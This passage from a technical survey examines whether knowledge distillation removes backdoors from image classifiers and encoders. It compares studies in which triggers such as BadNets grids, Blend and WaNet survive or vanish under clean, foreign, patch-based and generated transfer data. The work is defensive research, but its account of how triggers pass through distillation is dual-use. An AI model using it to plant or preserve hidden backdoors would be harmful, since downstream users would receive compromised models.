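where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ are the weights of the model after unlearning, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how far the student moves from the old weights. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the ability harder to relearn but required more training to recover the rest of the model's performance. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a publicly available model. UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the model lost 4.88 points on average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers attribute this to too little distillation data, which amounted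 to only 0.015% of the original training text.

The main experiments did not test backdoors. The transfer data in the language experiment included Korean text, so the student had examples of how to respond to Korean, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples for triggered inputs. The finding about weights still matters for partly re-initialized students, because the trigger rule may remain even if ASR is low right after distillation. Pang and colleagues did not fine-tune their students further to see whether the backdoor returned. The same question arises for language-model students that start from the same base model as their teacher.

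### Copying all the probabilities or only the top answer

The defender also chooses which of the teacher's outputs the student copies. Hard labels might pass on less of the backdoor than soft labels. Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the same partly re-initialized students. Soft labels gave an average ASR of 3.74% and clean accuracy of 91.59%, while hard labels gave 2.77% and 90.50%.

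The difference in ASR between soft and hard labels comes entirely from WaNet, the image-warping attack, which had an ASR of 9.86% with soft labels and 3.16% with hard ones. The other five attacks averaged 2.5% with soft labels and 2.7% with hard ones. Since the initialization method was the same, the teacher's smaller probabilities seem to have passed on something about the warp. With 5,000 images instead of 2,500, the WaNet ASR rose to 16.67%, while no other attack's rate moved by more than half a point. Fresh students may be safer here, because the ImageNet student that Lee, Kim and colleagues distilled from a WaNet teacher with soft labels had an ASR of only 0.09%.

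Hard labels reduced accuracy only slightly on images like the teacher's training data, because the teacher labels about 93% of them correctly. On images from a different source, hard labels reduced accuracy more and did not lower the average ASR.

### Copying an image encoder

Some teachers, such as image encoders, have no class probabilities to copy. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a user trains a small classifier on those features for a particular task. Developers often train encoders by contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The encoder learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture and different features to different pictures.

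The BadEncoder attack backdoors an encoder by changing its training so that triggered pictures get features like those of the target class. Another attack, BASSL, only adds the trigger to some of the unlabeled training pictures. In both cases the backdoor passes to the classifiers that users build on the encoder.

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, introduced BASSL together with a defense based on distillation. They used an existing method, CompRess, which replaces the missing classes with a set of reference pictures, or anchors. The teacher's features for a picture $x$ are more similar to those of some anchors than to others, and a softmax over these similarities gives a probability for each anchor $a_k$:

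$$p_k = \frac{\exp\big(T(x)\cdot T(a_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(T(x)\cdot T(a_j)/\tau\big)} \qquad q_k = \frac{\exp\big(S(x)\cdot T(a_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(S(x)\cdot T(a_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The student then learns to match $q$ to $p$ on a small set of clean, unlabeled images, much as a classifier would match class probabilities. Saha and colleagues assumed that a small clean set would not reduce accuracy. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), which presents another attack, later tested CompRess with clean sets of 25%, 10% and 5%. The ASR fell below 1%, but clean accuracy dropped significantly.

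Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, developed a method called MIMIC for cases with little data. The student has the teacher's architecture and random weights, and its loss has three parts:

$$d_{\cos}\big(T(x),S(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda_1\,L_{\text{con}}(S,x)\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_l \beta_l\left\|\frac{A_l^T}{\|A_l^T\|}-\frac{A_l^S}{\|A_l^S\|}\right\|$$

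Minimizing the cosine distance $d_{\cos}$ makes the student's features point in the same direction as the teacher's. The contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ trains the student on the clean pictures without using the teacher. The last term trains the student to respond to the same parts of a picture as the teacher by comparing their attention maps $A_l$, which record how strongly layer $l$ responds at each position.

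The weights $\beta_l$ determine which layers matter most. Han, Sun and colleagues set them by the mutual information between each layer's output and the encoder's final features, estimated on clean pictures. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The estimates rise with depth, and they conclude that benign knowledge sits mostly in the deepest layers. However, their proof applies to any network that passes information from layer to layer, and to triggered pictures as well as clean ones, so the method is mainly a way of copying deep layers more closely. This is consistent with the rising ratios of Pang and colleagues, who discard more of the deep weights, because MIMIC copies how the deep layers respond to clean pictures and takes none of their weights.

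With 2,000 clean images, MIMIC reduced the average ASR of BadEncoder from 97.67% to 8.14% and that of BASSL from 50.68% to 9.84%. Average accuracy did not fall, but for BadEncoder this was because classifiers on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, gained about seven points while the others lost two to four. In an extension to ordinary backdoored classifiers, MIMIC lowered accuracy by about six points. Han, Sun and colleagues also report MIMIC's accuracy with a clean teacher, but all three figures match those for the BadEncoder teacher to two decimal places. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce such a match, so this check deserves little weight.

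Copying the features alone was not safe. With a CIFAR-10 encoder and a traffic-sign classifier, MIMIC without the attention term and the layer weights left an ASR of 69.04%, against 1.36% for the full method. This is surprising because the student started from random weights and trained on clean data. The teacher's features for clean images probably carried some trace of the backdoor, since a weak student that responded to the trigger, a white square, without inheriting anything would have picked the attacker's class out of 43 only by coincidence. Features with hundreds of values can hold more of that trace than ten class probabilities can.

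A second study, *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024), compared different teachers and students. The teacher was the backdoored encoder after one of four repairs. The student was the backdoored encoder itself, a random encoder, or a "warm-up" encoder that had started from random weights and trained briefly on the clean pictures by contrastive learning. The defender had 5% of the pre-training data. The training loss came from neural attention distillation, which repairs a backdoored network instead of training a fresh one. Averaging the study's results over BadEncoder and BASSL gives an accuracy of 74.4% and an ASR of 80.6% without any defense.

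| Student's starting weights | Accuracy, four teachers (%) | ASR, four teachers (%) | Accuracy, fine-tuned teacher (%) | ASR, fine-tuned teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored encoder | 68.1 | 19.5 | 70.1 | 18.4 |
| Random | 63.3 | 12.8 | 69.9 | 11.7 |
| Warm-up | 68.6 | 13.2 | 69.5 | 12.1 |

Han, Song and colleagues recommend the warm-up student, which has the best balance across all four teachers. But the random student did just as well with the best teacher, which came from fine-tuning on clean data. The random student has a poor average mainly because other repair methods had damaged some of the teachers. In one case, its traffic-sign accuracy fell to 19.46%.

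Copying features directly may also have been safe in this study because the teacher had already been repaired. On traffic signs under BadEncoder, a warm-up student that matched the fine-tuned teacher's features had an ASR of 4.59%, while MIMIC's reduced version, which copied an unrepaired encoder, had 69.04%. The fine-tuned teacher's own ASR on that task was 5.23%, so there was little backdoor left to copy. Over all tasks, matching features and matching attention maps reduced accuracy by about the same amount, and the average ASR was 13.9% with features and 12.1% with attention maps.

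The defense was weakest against the BLTO attack, whose ASR fell only from 52.45% to 40.95%. The ASRs of two other recent attacks, CTRL and DRUPE, fell to 9.68% and 11.37%. BLTO optimizes the trigger and the encoder's features together. Han, Song and colleagues think this entangles the backdoor with the features that describe ordinary pictures, so a student that copies those features also copies part of the backdoor.

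## Distilling on real data of a different kind

The defenders so far all had some clean images of the kind the teacher trained on. Someone who downloads a model may have none, because the images are private or belong to a company. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2020) gives the example of a face-recognition model that Facebook trained on four million confidential photographs. Such a defender can still collect many images of other kinds, called out-of-distribution images, or foreign images for short, and run them through the teacher.

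### Why unrelated images still teach the task

A classifier gives an answer for every input, even one that belongs to none of its classes. If the road-sign teacher receives a photograph of a red plate, its logits for stop, speed limit and warning might be 2, 1.5 and 1. The top answer, "stop", is useless as a label, but the soft label at a temperature of 3 is 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28, which shows that something red and round counts slightly toward "stop". To match thousands of such answers, the student has to respond to colors, edges and shapes much as the teacher does, and it can then use those responses to classify real signs.

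Distillation can work with very little data. Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, trained students from random weights on altered crops of a single picture. Using a street scene and an ImageNet teacher that was 69.5% accurate, a larger student reached 69.0% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some of its final-layer neurons responded to pandas and lifeboats, though it had seen neither. The same student reached only 43.8% when it copied just the teacher's top answers (hard labels) instead of its full probabilities (soft labels), so the smaller probabilities held much of the useful information. The gap was far smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, where students reached 93.3% with soft labels and 91.9% with hard ones.

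The student's accuracy depends on what the picture shows. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 69.3% with crops from an image of random noise, 88.2% with crops from a Hubble photograph of deep space, and 93.3% with crops from a picture crowded with animals. On ImageNet, it learned nothing from the noise image. Asano and Saeed conclude that dense, detailed pictures work best.

Nayak and colleagues found that the way the teacher classifies the foreign images also matters. A teacher tends to put most of them into a few of its classes, and the student then learns distorted boundaries between classes. To prevent this, they go through unlabeled images one at a time and keep an image only if the class the teacher predicts for it has not yet filled its equal share of the transfer set. In one comparison, they used pure noise images to distill a CIFAR-10 teacher that had 83.0% accuracy. The student reached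 47.5% with unbalanced noise and 67.4% with noise balanced across the teacher's ten classes. A balanced mixture of house numbers and photographs gave 79.2%, compared with 81.8% for a student distilled on the teacher's own training data.

None of these teachers had a backdoor, so the experiments show only that a student can learn the clean task from images unlike the teacher's training data. They still give a defender some reason to worry, because a student that learns to recognize pandas from crops of a street photo might learn to recognize a trigger in the same way.

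### Six backdoors and three foreign datasets

Pang and colleagues also distilled their six backdoored CIFAR-10 teachers using images from other datasets, with the same partly re-initialized students as before. They used 2,500 traffic-sign images from GTSRB, 2,500 photographs from Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and Tiny-ImageNet++, a set they built of 20,000 images spread evenly over 1,000 classes. The first column of figures repeats their results with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images for comparison.

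| Attack | Student ASR (%), CIFAR-10 images | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.00 | 11.30 | 4.47 | 3.03 |
| Blend | 4.90 | 6.68 | 61.75 | 11.87 |
| Input-aware | 1.96 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Clean-label | 1.81 | 3.49 | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| Sig | 0.91 | 0.98 | 14.58 | 17.79 |
| WaNet | 9.86 | 83.89 | 7.62 | 22.60 |
| **Mean ASR** | 3.74 | 17.99 | 15.32 | 9.71 |
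| **Mean clean accuracy** | 91.59 | 82.59 | 91.06 | 91.99 |

The results varied widely by attack, which the averages obscure. Distilling on traffic signs removed five of the six backdoors reasonably well (average ASR 4.8%) but left WaNet at 83.89%. Tiny-ImageNet reduced WaNet to 7.62% but left Blend at 61.75%. The larger set has the best average of the three only because its ASR on Blend was much lower than Tiny-ImageNet's. Over the other five attacks, its mean ASR was 9.3%, against 6.0% for Tiny-ImageNet.

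None of this was visible in clean accuracy. The Tiny-ImageNet student on which the Blend trigger still worked more than half the time was 92.88% accurate, almost the same as the 93.16% of the student distilled on CIFAR-10 images. Only distilling on traffic signs, which are a poor substitute for photographs of animals and vehicles, lowered accuracy much, by about ten points from the teachers' average of 92.74%.

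Pang and colleagues also varied the number of images from 500 to 5,000. More images generally meant higher accuracy and a lower ASR, but with Tiny-ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet++ the ASR of Blend, Sig and WaNet went up. They then kept the total at 2,000 images and varied how many classes of Tiny-ImageNet++ the images came from. Accuracy hardly changed, while the ASR tended to fall as the number of classes rose. The low ASR for Blend with the full Tiny-ImageNet++ may therefore be due more to its 1,000 classes than to its 20,000 images, although it differs from Tiny-ImageNet in both respects.

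### Patches from a single picture

The results were much worse in the experiment by Hong and colleagues, who distilled backdoored CIFAR-10 teachers with the single-picture method of Asano and Saeed. The method turns one large picture into thousands of small training images, called patches. For each patch, a program does the following:

1. It cuts a random square out of the picture, half as wide as the picture's shorter side. For a picture of 2,560 by 1,920 pixels, the square measures 960 by 960.
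2. It picks a random region covering between 0.2% and 100% of that square and resizes it to 1.42 times the width of the final patch, or about 45 pixels for CIFAR-10.
3. It rotates and slants the result by random angles of up to 30 degrees, and flips it vertically and horizontally, each with a probability of one half.
4. It cuts the middle out at the final size, 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the blank corners left by the rotation.
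5. Half the time, it shifts the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

A patch may show a whole shop front or only a blurred edge, and a person can seldom tell what it shows. During training, another step, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one patch over part of another. The teacher and student both receive the mixed image, and the student learns to match the teacher's soft label for it.

Hong and colleagues took 10,000 patches that Asano and Saeed had already prepared, applied CutMix to all of them, and trained small fresh students on them for 500 epochs. No patch contained a trigger, and the teacher was not used to make them. The table compares these students with those they distilled from the same teachers on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.

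| Trigger | Teacher accuracy / ASR (%) | Student on clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy / ASR (%) | Student on patches, accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | 93.8 / 100 | 77.5 / 11.1 | 82.3 / 100 |
| BadNets, grid in the corner | 92.1 / 99.9 | 74.6 / 4.3 | 79.8 / 99.6 |

Both backdoors passed to the students almost intact. In each case, the student distilled on patches also scored about five points higher on the clean task than the student distilled on real images, so a defender comparing the two on accuracy alone would choose the backdoored student. Some backdoors, such as the one with the faint ℓ0-invisible trigger, did not transfer.

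This experiment also lacks a control with a clean teacher, and a student trained on such unusual data might be fragile. But fragility alone is unlikely to make the student assign 99.6% of images with a small grid in the corner to the one class the attacker chose.

### How images without a trigger can pass it on

The students in these experiments started from random weights, so the backdoor must have come through the teacher's answers to the patches. This could happen in two ways, which correspond to the first two of the four conditions for safe distillation. Some foreign images may resemble the trigger closely enough to activate the teacher's backdoor. Or the teacher's soft labels may carry traces of the trigger rule even on images that look nothing like the trigger, which Hong and colleagues call "bad supervision".

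The resemblance explanation fits the failures that Pang and colleagues found. Their BadNets trigger is a 3×3 checkerboard in one corner, and their clean-label trigger puts one in each corner. Ordinary photographs rarely contain either, and neither backdoor survived distillation on photographs. Distillation was worst at removing Blend, Sig and WaNet, which change the whole image. Blend's pattern in these teachers was random noise. Pang and colleagues suspect that some web images contain light noise or distortion, which would explain why using more of them raised the ASR. They also suspect that the plain circles and triangles of traffic signs activate the warping backdoor, though they don't test this.

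Their comparison of soft and hard labels supports the same conclusion. With Tiny-ImageNet, Blend's ASR was 61.75% under soft labels and 69.48% under hard labels, so the teacher's top predictions were enough to transfer the backdoor, without the small probabilities that hard labels discard.

The road-sign example shows why hard labels might fail on foreign images in particular. Suppose there is a lemon on the red plate, and its yellow patch raises the backdoored teacher's speed-limit logit by 1, from 1.5 to 2.5. The speed-limit share of the soft label rises from 0.33 to 0.41, and the top answer changes from "stop" to "speed limit". In the earlier example of a stop sign in front of yellow leaves, the same increase left the top answer at "stop". Because the teacher has less confidence on the plate than on a stop sign, even a weak trigger response can decide its answer there. Hong and colleagues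 similarly think that foreign inputs, on which the teacher has little confidence, can activate some of the same neurons as the trigger.

They looked for direct evidence in a small study. They collected a backdoored teacher's logits for 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images and 9,000 triggered ones, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. They then applied it to the teacher's logits for the patches, and called the share classified as triggered the plausible poison ratio. This ratio was three to four times higher for the Trojan watermark, which passed to the student, than for the ℓ0-invisible trigger, which did not.

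This is only weak evidence for the resemblance explanation, because the study compares one backdoor that passed with one that failed, and the two could differ in many other ways. The regression uses ten logits per image and no information about neurons, so it can also flag a patch that the teacher assigns to the target class for a reason other than a backdoor. Hong and colleagues present the idea as a possible explanation of the risk, not as an established cause.

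The main evidence that resemblance is not a complete explanation is the BadNets grid, whose ASR was 99.6% in the student. Hong and colleagues remark that a small local trigger is less likely to appear in altered real images than a watermark that looks like random noise. Soft labels that leak the backdoor would explain the grid's success, and Asano and Saeed's panda neurons show how much a fresh student can learn about things absent from its training images. But the evidence for a leak comes mostly from ruling out other explanations, since nobody in these experiments measured how a backdoored teacher's soft labels on patches differ from a clean teacher's.

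CutMix might also be responsible, although Hong and colleagues don't discuss it. At their setting, most pasted rectangles are either very small or cover nearly the whole image. A small, sharp-edged rectangle, sometimes in a corner, somewhat resembles the BadNets grid. Repeating the distillation without CutMix would test this.

Lee and colleagues conclude that distillation does not remove malicious rules within the support of the transfer data, and switching to a different kind of image changes that support. A pattern that never occurs in photographs of animals and vehicles may be common in crops of a street photograph, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the new images contain it.

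### Why the two experiments came out so differently

Both groups started from similar BadNets teachers, but the attack success rate was 3% to 11% for Pang and colleagues' students, distilled on foreign images, and 99.6% for Hong and colleagues' student, distilled on patches. This may seem odd, because Pang and colleagues' students kept about four-fifths of the backdoored weights and Hong and colleagues' student kept none.

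One likely reason is how much the student has to learn from the foreign images. Pang and colleagues' partly re-initialized students needed only a little correction from the teacher, and on the smaller sets they trained with 250,000 images in total, counting repeats. Hong and colleagues' student trained with five million and learned everything from the teacher's outputs on them. If those outputs contain a trace of the trigger rule, the fresh student has far more opportunity to learn it.

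The transfer images also differ. Tiny-ImageNet consists of whole photographs, while most patches show nothing recognizable. Some of the photographs show the same kinds of things as CIFAR-10, and the teacher's outputs on those are much like its outputs on its own data. Pang and colleagues think a more diverse set works better partly because it is more likely to include such images.

The attacks and networks also differ. Pang and colleagues did not test the Trojan watermark, and their ResNet-18 is much larger than the WideResNet-16-2 that Hong and colleagues used as a teacher. Neither group reports a fresh student distilled on Tiny-ImageNet or a partly re-initialized one distilled on patches, so how much each difference contributed is unknown. These results don't show that keeping the teacher's weights is safer in general. Some of the Blend and WaNet backdoors that survived in Pang and colleagues'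 experiment may have been left over in the weights, because the foreign images did not overwrite them.

### Choosing a stand-in set

The best substitute is a set of images of the same classes from another source. *REFINE* (2025) offers limited evidence for this. Its defense trains no student and instead transforms each input before the backdoored model receives it. Like distillation, though, it needs unlabeled images and uses the backdoored model's predictions as labels. With images from CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but a different mix of pictures, it cut the ASR of a BadNets model from 100% to 1.40% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. This result covers only one attack, and one of the easier ones to defend against. For road signs, a comparable choice would be photographs of signs from another country.

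If no such set exists, whole photographs of many different subjects are better than a narrow collection, patches from one picture, or noise. For a given number of images, more classes are better than more images per class. Adding more images of the same kind can make the result worse, as it did for three of the six attacks.

Balancing the set by the teacher's predictions improves accuracy when the teacher is clean, but it needs care when the teacher may be backdoored. If the teacher puts too many foreign images in the target class because they activate the backdoor, a quota limits how many of them reach the student. If few foreign images belong in that class, the program keeps searching until the quota is full, and it may select exactly the images that resemble the trigger. Nayak and colleagues did not test backdoored teachers, so neither effect has been measured. A cautious defender can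 leave a quota unfilled when the only images that fit it are unrelated to the class.

Hard labels are not worth using here. On Tiny-ImageNet they lowered Pang and colleagues' average accuracy by 2.3 points and slightly raised average attack success rate, from 15.32% to 16.53%.

Since distilling on traffic signs failed against WaNet and distilling on Tiny-ImageNet failed against Blend, a defender could also distill one student on each of two unrelated datasets and compare their predictions on incoming images. Images on which the students disagree would deserve a closer look, much like the training images that Yoshida and Fujino flag by comparing teacher and student. The comparison would miss any backdoor that survives in both students, and the defender would have twice as many ordinary mistakes to sort through. None of the experiments above tested this method.

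Even a modest number of real in-distribution images is worth some effort to obtain, whatever foreign set the defender chooses. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, distilling on 2,500 in-distribution images gave a lower mean ASR than distilling on 20,000 varied foreign images, with almost the same clean accuracy.

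## Distilling on inputs generated with the teacher's help

A defender without suitable images can also generate them, using the teacher as a guide. Researchers developed this approach to compress models whose training data is private. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, argue that outside images are often a poor substitute for private data, because the data that owners withhold, such as medical images, also tends to be hard to imitate.

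When a suspect teacher's outputs determine which inputs the student trains on, those inputs may contain the trigger even though nobody put it there. A defender who collects photographs avoids this risk because the teacher has no part in choosing them.

### Searching for inputs on which the models disagree

Micaelli and Storkey call their method zero-shot knowledge transfer, or ZSKT. It uses a third network, the generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image. Training repeats these steps, 80,000 times for CIFAR-10:

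1. Draw a batch of random lists, each with 100 numbers, and turn them into images with the generator.
2. Run the images through the teacher and the student, and change the generator's weights by one gradient step that increases the KL divergence between the two outputs. The teacher's weights never change.
3. Train the student on the images for ten gradient steps that reduce the same divergence.

The generator $G$ and the student therefore pull one quantity in opposite directions:

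$$\min_S\;\max_G\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[D_{KL}\big(T(G(z))\,\|\,S(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the list of random numbers. The student takes ten steps for each generator step, so it largely learns to match the teacher on one batch before the next. The same images then no longer produce much disagreement between student and teacher, and the generator's weights move toward producing a different kind of input.

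The images start as coarse textures, and after about a tenth of the training run most are fine patterns that mean little to a person. A student can still learn the task from them. With a clean WideResNet-16-2 teacher that was 94.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-16-1 student reached 82.4%.

Micaelli and Storkey also measured how closely the student follows the teacher away from real images. They took test images that both networks classified alike and altered each one in small steps that moved the student's answer toward another class. At every step they compared the probabilities the two networks gave the new class. On CIFAR-10 the gap averaged 0.22 for the ZSKT student and 0.68 for a student distilled on real data. The closer match is an advantage if the teacher has no backdoor, but a triggered input is usually a real image with a small alteration, so a student that follows the teacher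 this closely around real images may also learn the backdoor.

### Making the images more like the training data

Fang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, try to recover images like those the teacher trained on. Earlier methods with the same aim often produced near-duplicates. Their method, CMI, trains a generator to minimize a weighted sum of four terms:

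$$w_1L_{bn}\;+\;w_2L_{cls}\;+\;w_3L_{adv}\;+\;w_4L_{cr}$$

- $L_{bn}$ uses the teacher's batch-normalization layers, which store the mean and variance of each channel's activity over the training data. The term is small when a batch of generated images produces similar means and variances.
- $L_{cls}$ is the cross-entropy between the teacher's output and a class picked in advance, so it is small when the teacher confidently assigns the image to that class.
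- $L_{adv}$ rewards disagreement between teacher and student, as in ZSKT. Fang and colleagues count it only for images on which the two networks have the same top answer, because they think that larger disagreements may come from mere outliers.
- $L_{cr}$ is a contrastive loss of the kind used to train image encoders. Here it makes the generated images differ from one another.

CMI generates images one batch at a time. For each batch, it starts with a new generator and new random numbers, adjusts both until the total loss is low, and stores the finished images in a bank. Each new batch has to differ from the images already in the bank. The student then learns to match the teacher on the stored images.

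The extra terms improve accuracy considerably. With a clean WideResNet-40-2 teacher on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-16-1 student reached 83.7% with ZSKT and 90.0% with CMI, compared with 91.1% for the same network trained on real, labeled data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a CMI student reached 64.0%, within one percentage point of the network trained on real data.

When the teacher may be backdoored, generating images that resemble its training data has a drawback. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, a tenth of each teacher's training images carried the trigger, so a method that recovered the training data perfectly would also recover the triggered images.

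### Why the search can lead to the trigger

Hong and colleagues explain how searching for inputs on which the student and teacher disagree might find a trigger the defender doesn't know about. The trigger stands out more as the student gets better at the clean task. In the road-sign example, the half-trained student ignores the yellow sticker, so its KL divergence from the teacher is higher on the stickered stop sign (0.42) than on the plain one (0.10). Once the student has learned the plain sign perfectly, the figures are 0.89 and zero.

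In symbols, let $x_0$ be an image that the teacher does not assign to the target class and $\delta_t$ the true trigger. If the student ignores the trigger, then $S(x_0+\delta_t)=S(x_0)$, and

$$D_{KL}\big(T(x_0+\delta_t)\|S(x_0+\delta_t)\big)=D_{KL}\big(T(x_0+\delta_t)\|S(x_0)\big)\;\ge\;D_{KL}\big(T(x_0)\|S(x_0)\big)$$

Hong and colleagues then suppose that the search adds a pattern $\delta_p$ of limited size to $x_0$ to maximize the disagreement. They conclude that $\delta_p$ has a nonzero probability of lying close to $\delta_t$.

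For the inequality to hold, the student must already be roughly right about $x_0$, in addition to not knowing the trigger, because a student that classifies the plain stop sign as a speed-limit sign agrees with the teacher more once the sticker is on. It is plausible that the student is roughly right after some training, but not at the start.

The argument also assumes a limited change to a given image, but ZSKT has no starting image and sets no limit on the size of a change. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the missing limit and suggest that a small learning rate may still lead the search to the trigger.

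More important, the inequality only compares an image with and without the trigger, and many other inputs may produce just as much disagreement. Micaelli and Storkey used teachers without backdoors and observed that their generator makes adversarial examples, which are images with slight changes that alter the teacher's answer. A generator could produce only those throughout training. The generator also follows gradients, so it is unlikely to find a trigger unless incomplete versions of the pattern already shift the teacher's output. A nonzero probability of finding the trigger could still be one in a million, so only experiments can show how often the search succeeds.

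Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion more directly in *DHBE*. Their version of the search measures disagreement as the average absolute difference between the two models' logits. Each time the student learns to match the teacher on the current images, the generator produces new ones on which the two models disagree, until the student's outputs approach the teacher's over the entire input space. That space includes triggered inputs, so the researchers expect the student to learn the backdoor too unless something in the training prevents it.

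CMI needs a different explanation, because its disagreement term doesn't reward an image like a stickered stop sign, for which the teacher's top answer is "speed limit" and the student's is "stop". Hong and colleagues ran CMI with its developers' code and settings, so the disagreement term probably worked this way in their experiments too. CMI's class term could instead lead to the trigger, which is an easy way to make a backdoored teacher confident in the target class. Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting backdoors, relies on the same shortcut: it computes the smallest pattern that moves images into each class and flags the class that needs the smallest one.

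The batch-normalization term could also lead to generated images that activate the backdoor. Suppose a channel outputs 0 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones, and a tenth of the teacher's training images had the trigger. The layer then stores a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. If no generated image activates the channel, its mean and variance on those images are both 0, and the term penalizes the difference. Images that activate the channel reduce the penalty, whether or not they look like the trigger to a person.

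### Ten backdoors under ZSKT

Hong and colleagues ran ZSKT on the same ten WideResNet-16-2 teachers that they distilled on clean images, again with a WideResNet-16-1 student. All ten teachers had an ASR above 94%.

| Trigger | Student accuracy (%) | Student ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid in the corner | 71.9 | 96.9 |
| Trojan, 3×3 square | 80.9 | 96.8 |
| Trojan, watermark | 82.7 | 93.9 |
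| Blend | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| Trojan, 8×8 square | 80.5 | 57.2 |
| BadNets, square in the corner | 80.8 | 37.8 |
| Clean-label | 76.8 | 17.5 |
| Invisible (ℓ0) | 72.8 | 8.3 |
| Invisible (ℓ2) | 82.0 | 0.3 |
| Sig | 77.9 | 0.0 |

The average ASR was 48.3%, compared with 5.5% for the students distilled on clean images. Average clean accuracy was 78.3%, almost three points higher than with clean images, so it did not reveal the backdoor.

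Results for individual triggers vary between runs. In a second run without any defense, the BadNets grid had an ASR of 87.8% instead of 96.9%. Such variation is far too small to explain the gap between the top three triggers and the bottom three, but the order of the middle triggers may not be reliable.

Hong and colleagues think that some triggers are not strong enough to pass to the student without real data. They note that Sig, the clean-label trigger and the ℓ2-invisible trigger, which all failed, are not confined to one small region. They think the clean-label attack also failed because it depends on adversarial examples, and the teacher's soft labels smooth the class boundaries that such examples exploit.

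How spread out a trigger is doesn't predict the results well, however. The Trojan watermark and the Blend pattern are spread out too, and their ASRs were 93.9% and 74.4%. Both BadNets triggers sit in a corner, yet the grid transferred to the student almost completely and the square only partly. The results may depend more on how much a rough imitation of the pattern changes the teacher's output, since that determines whether the generator can approach the trigger step by step. Nobody has measured this for the ten teachers.

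Hong and colleagues looked directly for trigger-like images by applying the logistic regression from their study of patches to the generated images. This time they found no clear pattern, and they suspect that the mechanism is more complicated. The experiment shows that ZSKT can pass on a backdoor, but not whether it does so by reproducing the trigger.

### A deeper teacher and simpler images

The BadNets grid backdoor passed to the student from the small teacher, but not from a WideResNet-40-2 teacher, which has about three times as many weights. With the larger teacher, the ZSKT student had an ASR of 4.6% and a clean accuracy of 84.2%. A student distilled from the same teacher on 10,000 clean images had a similar ASR of 4.7% but an accuracy of 72.0%, so the generated images were the better choice in this case.

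In another comparison from the same test, Hong and colleagues found that the Trojan watermark also transferred less completely, with an ASR of 54.5% instead of 93.9%. They label that teacher as the small network, but its accuracy and ASR match those of the larger one, and they discuss the comparison as one of depth, so the label is probably a mistake. They suggest that a larger network may be better at passing on clean knowledge, but this is a guess based on one or two triggers on a single larger network. A defender can't rely on this effect anyway, because a backdoor with an ASR of 54.5% still works.

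GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, gave the opposite result. A ZSKT student of a teacher with the BadNets grid reached 87.0% accuracy and an ASR of 99.5%, slightly above the teacher's 98.8%. Every attack that Hong and colleagues tested on GTSRB passed to the student. In a student distilled on clean photographs of signs, the same grid had an ASR of only 0.3%. GTSRB therefore had the best results of any dataset with ordinary distillation and the worst with generated images.

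Hong and colleagues suggest that traffic signs have simple features that take up little of the network, leaving more room for the trigger's features. ZSKT would then depend more on the trigger to find disagreement. CIFAR-10 needs more of the network's capacity, so the trigger competes with many other features. This explanation implies that a larger CIFAR-10 teacher would have more room for the trigger, so it doesn't by itself explain why the larger teacher passed on less of the backdoor.

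### Better-looking images did not help

For both the Trojan watermark and the BadNets square, the student's ASR was higher with CMI than with ZSKT, even though CMI's images look more like photographs. For the Trojan watermark, the CMI student had a clean accuracy of 89.1% and an ASR of 99.0%, compared with 82.7% and 93.9% for the ZSKT student. For the BadNets square, the ASR was 95.9% with CMI and 37.8% with ZSKT. The two tests may have used different teachers, because Hong and colleagues list slightly different figures for the teacher in the CMI test, but the BadNets difference is large.

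Hong and colleagues conclude that improving the visual quality of the images does not remove the triggers. Higher-quality images raised the student's clean accuracy but did not make it more secure. A defender who tried several data-free methods and kept the most accurate student would have kept the one with the more complete backdoor for both triggers. Inspecting the images is not a safeguard either, since none of the examples the researchers inspected visibly contained a trigger.

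### Newer methods, larger images and diffusion models

In *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ZSKT and CMI along with two other methods, DFQ and NAYER (2024). Their teachers came from non-transferable learning, which trains a model to work on one kind of image and fail on another. The training pushes the model to make its outputs and internal features on the second kind as different as possible from those on the first. If the second kind is images with a trigger, and the model learns to assign them all to one designated class, the result is a backdoor.

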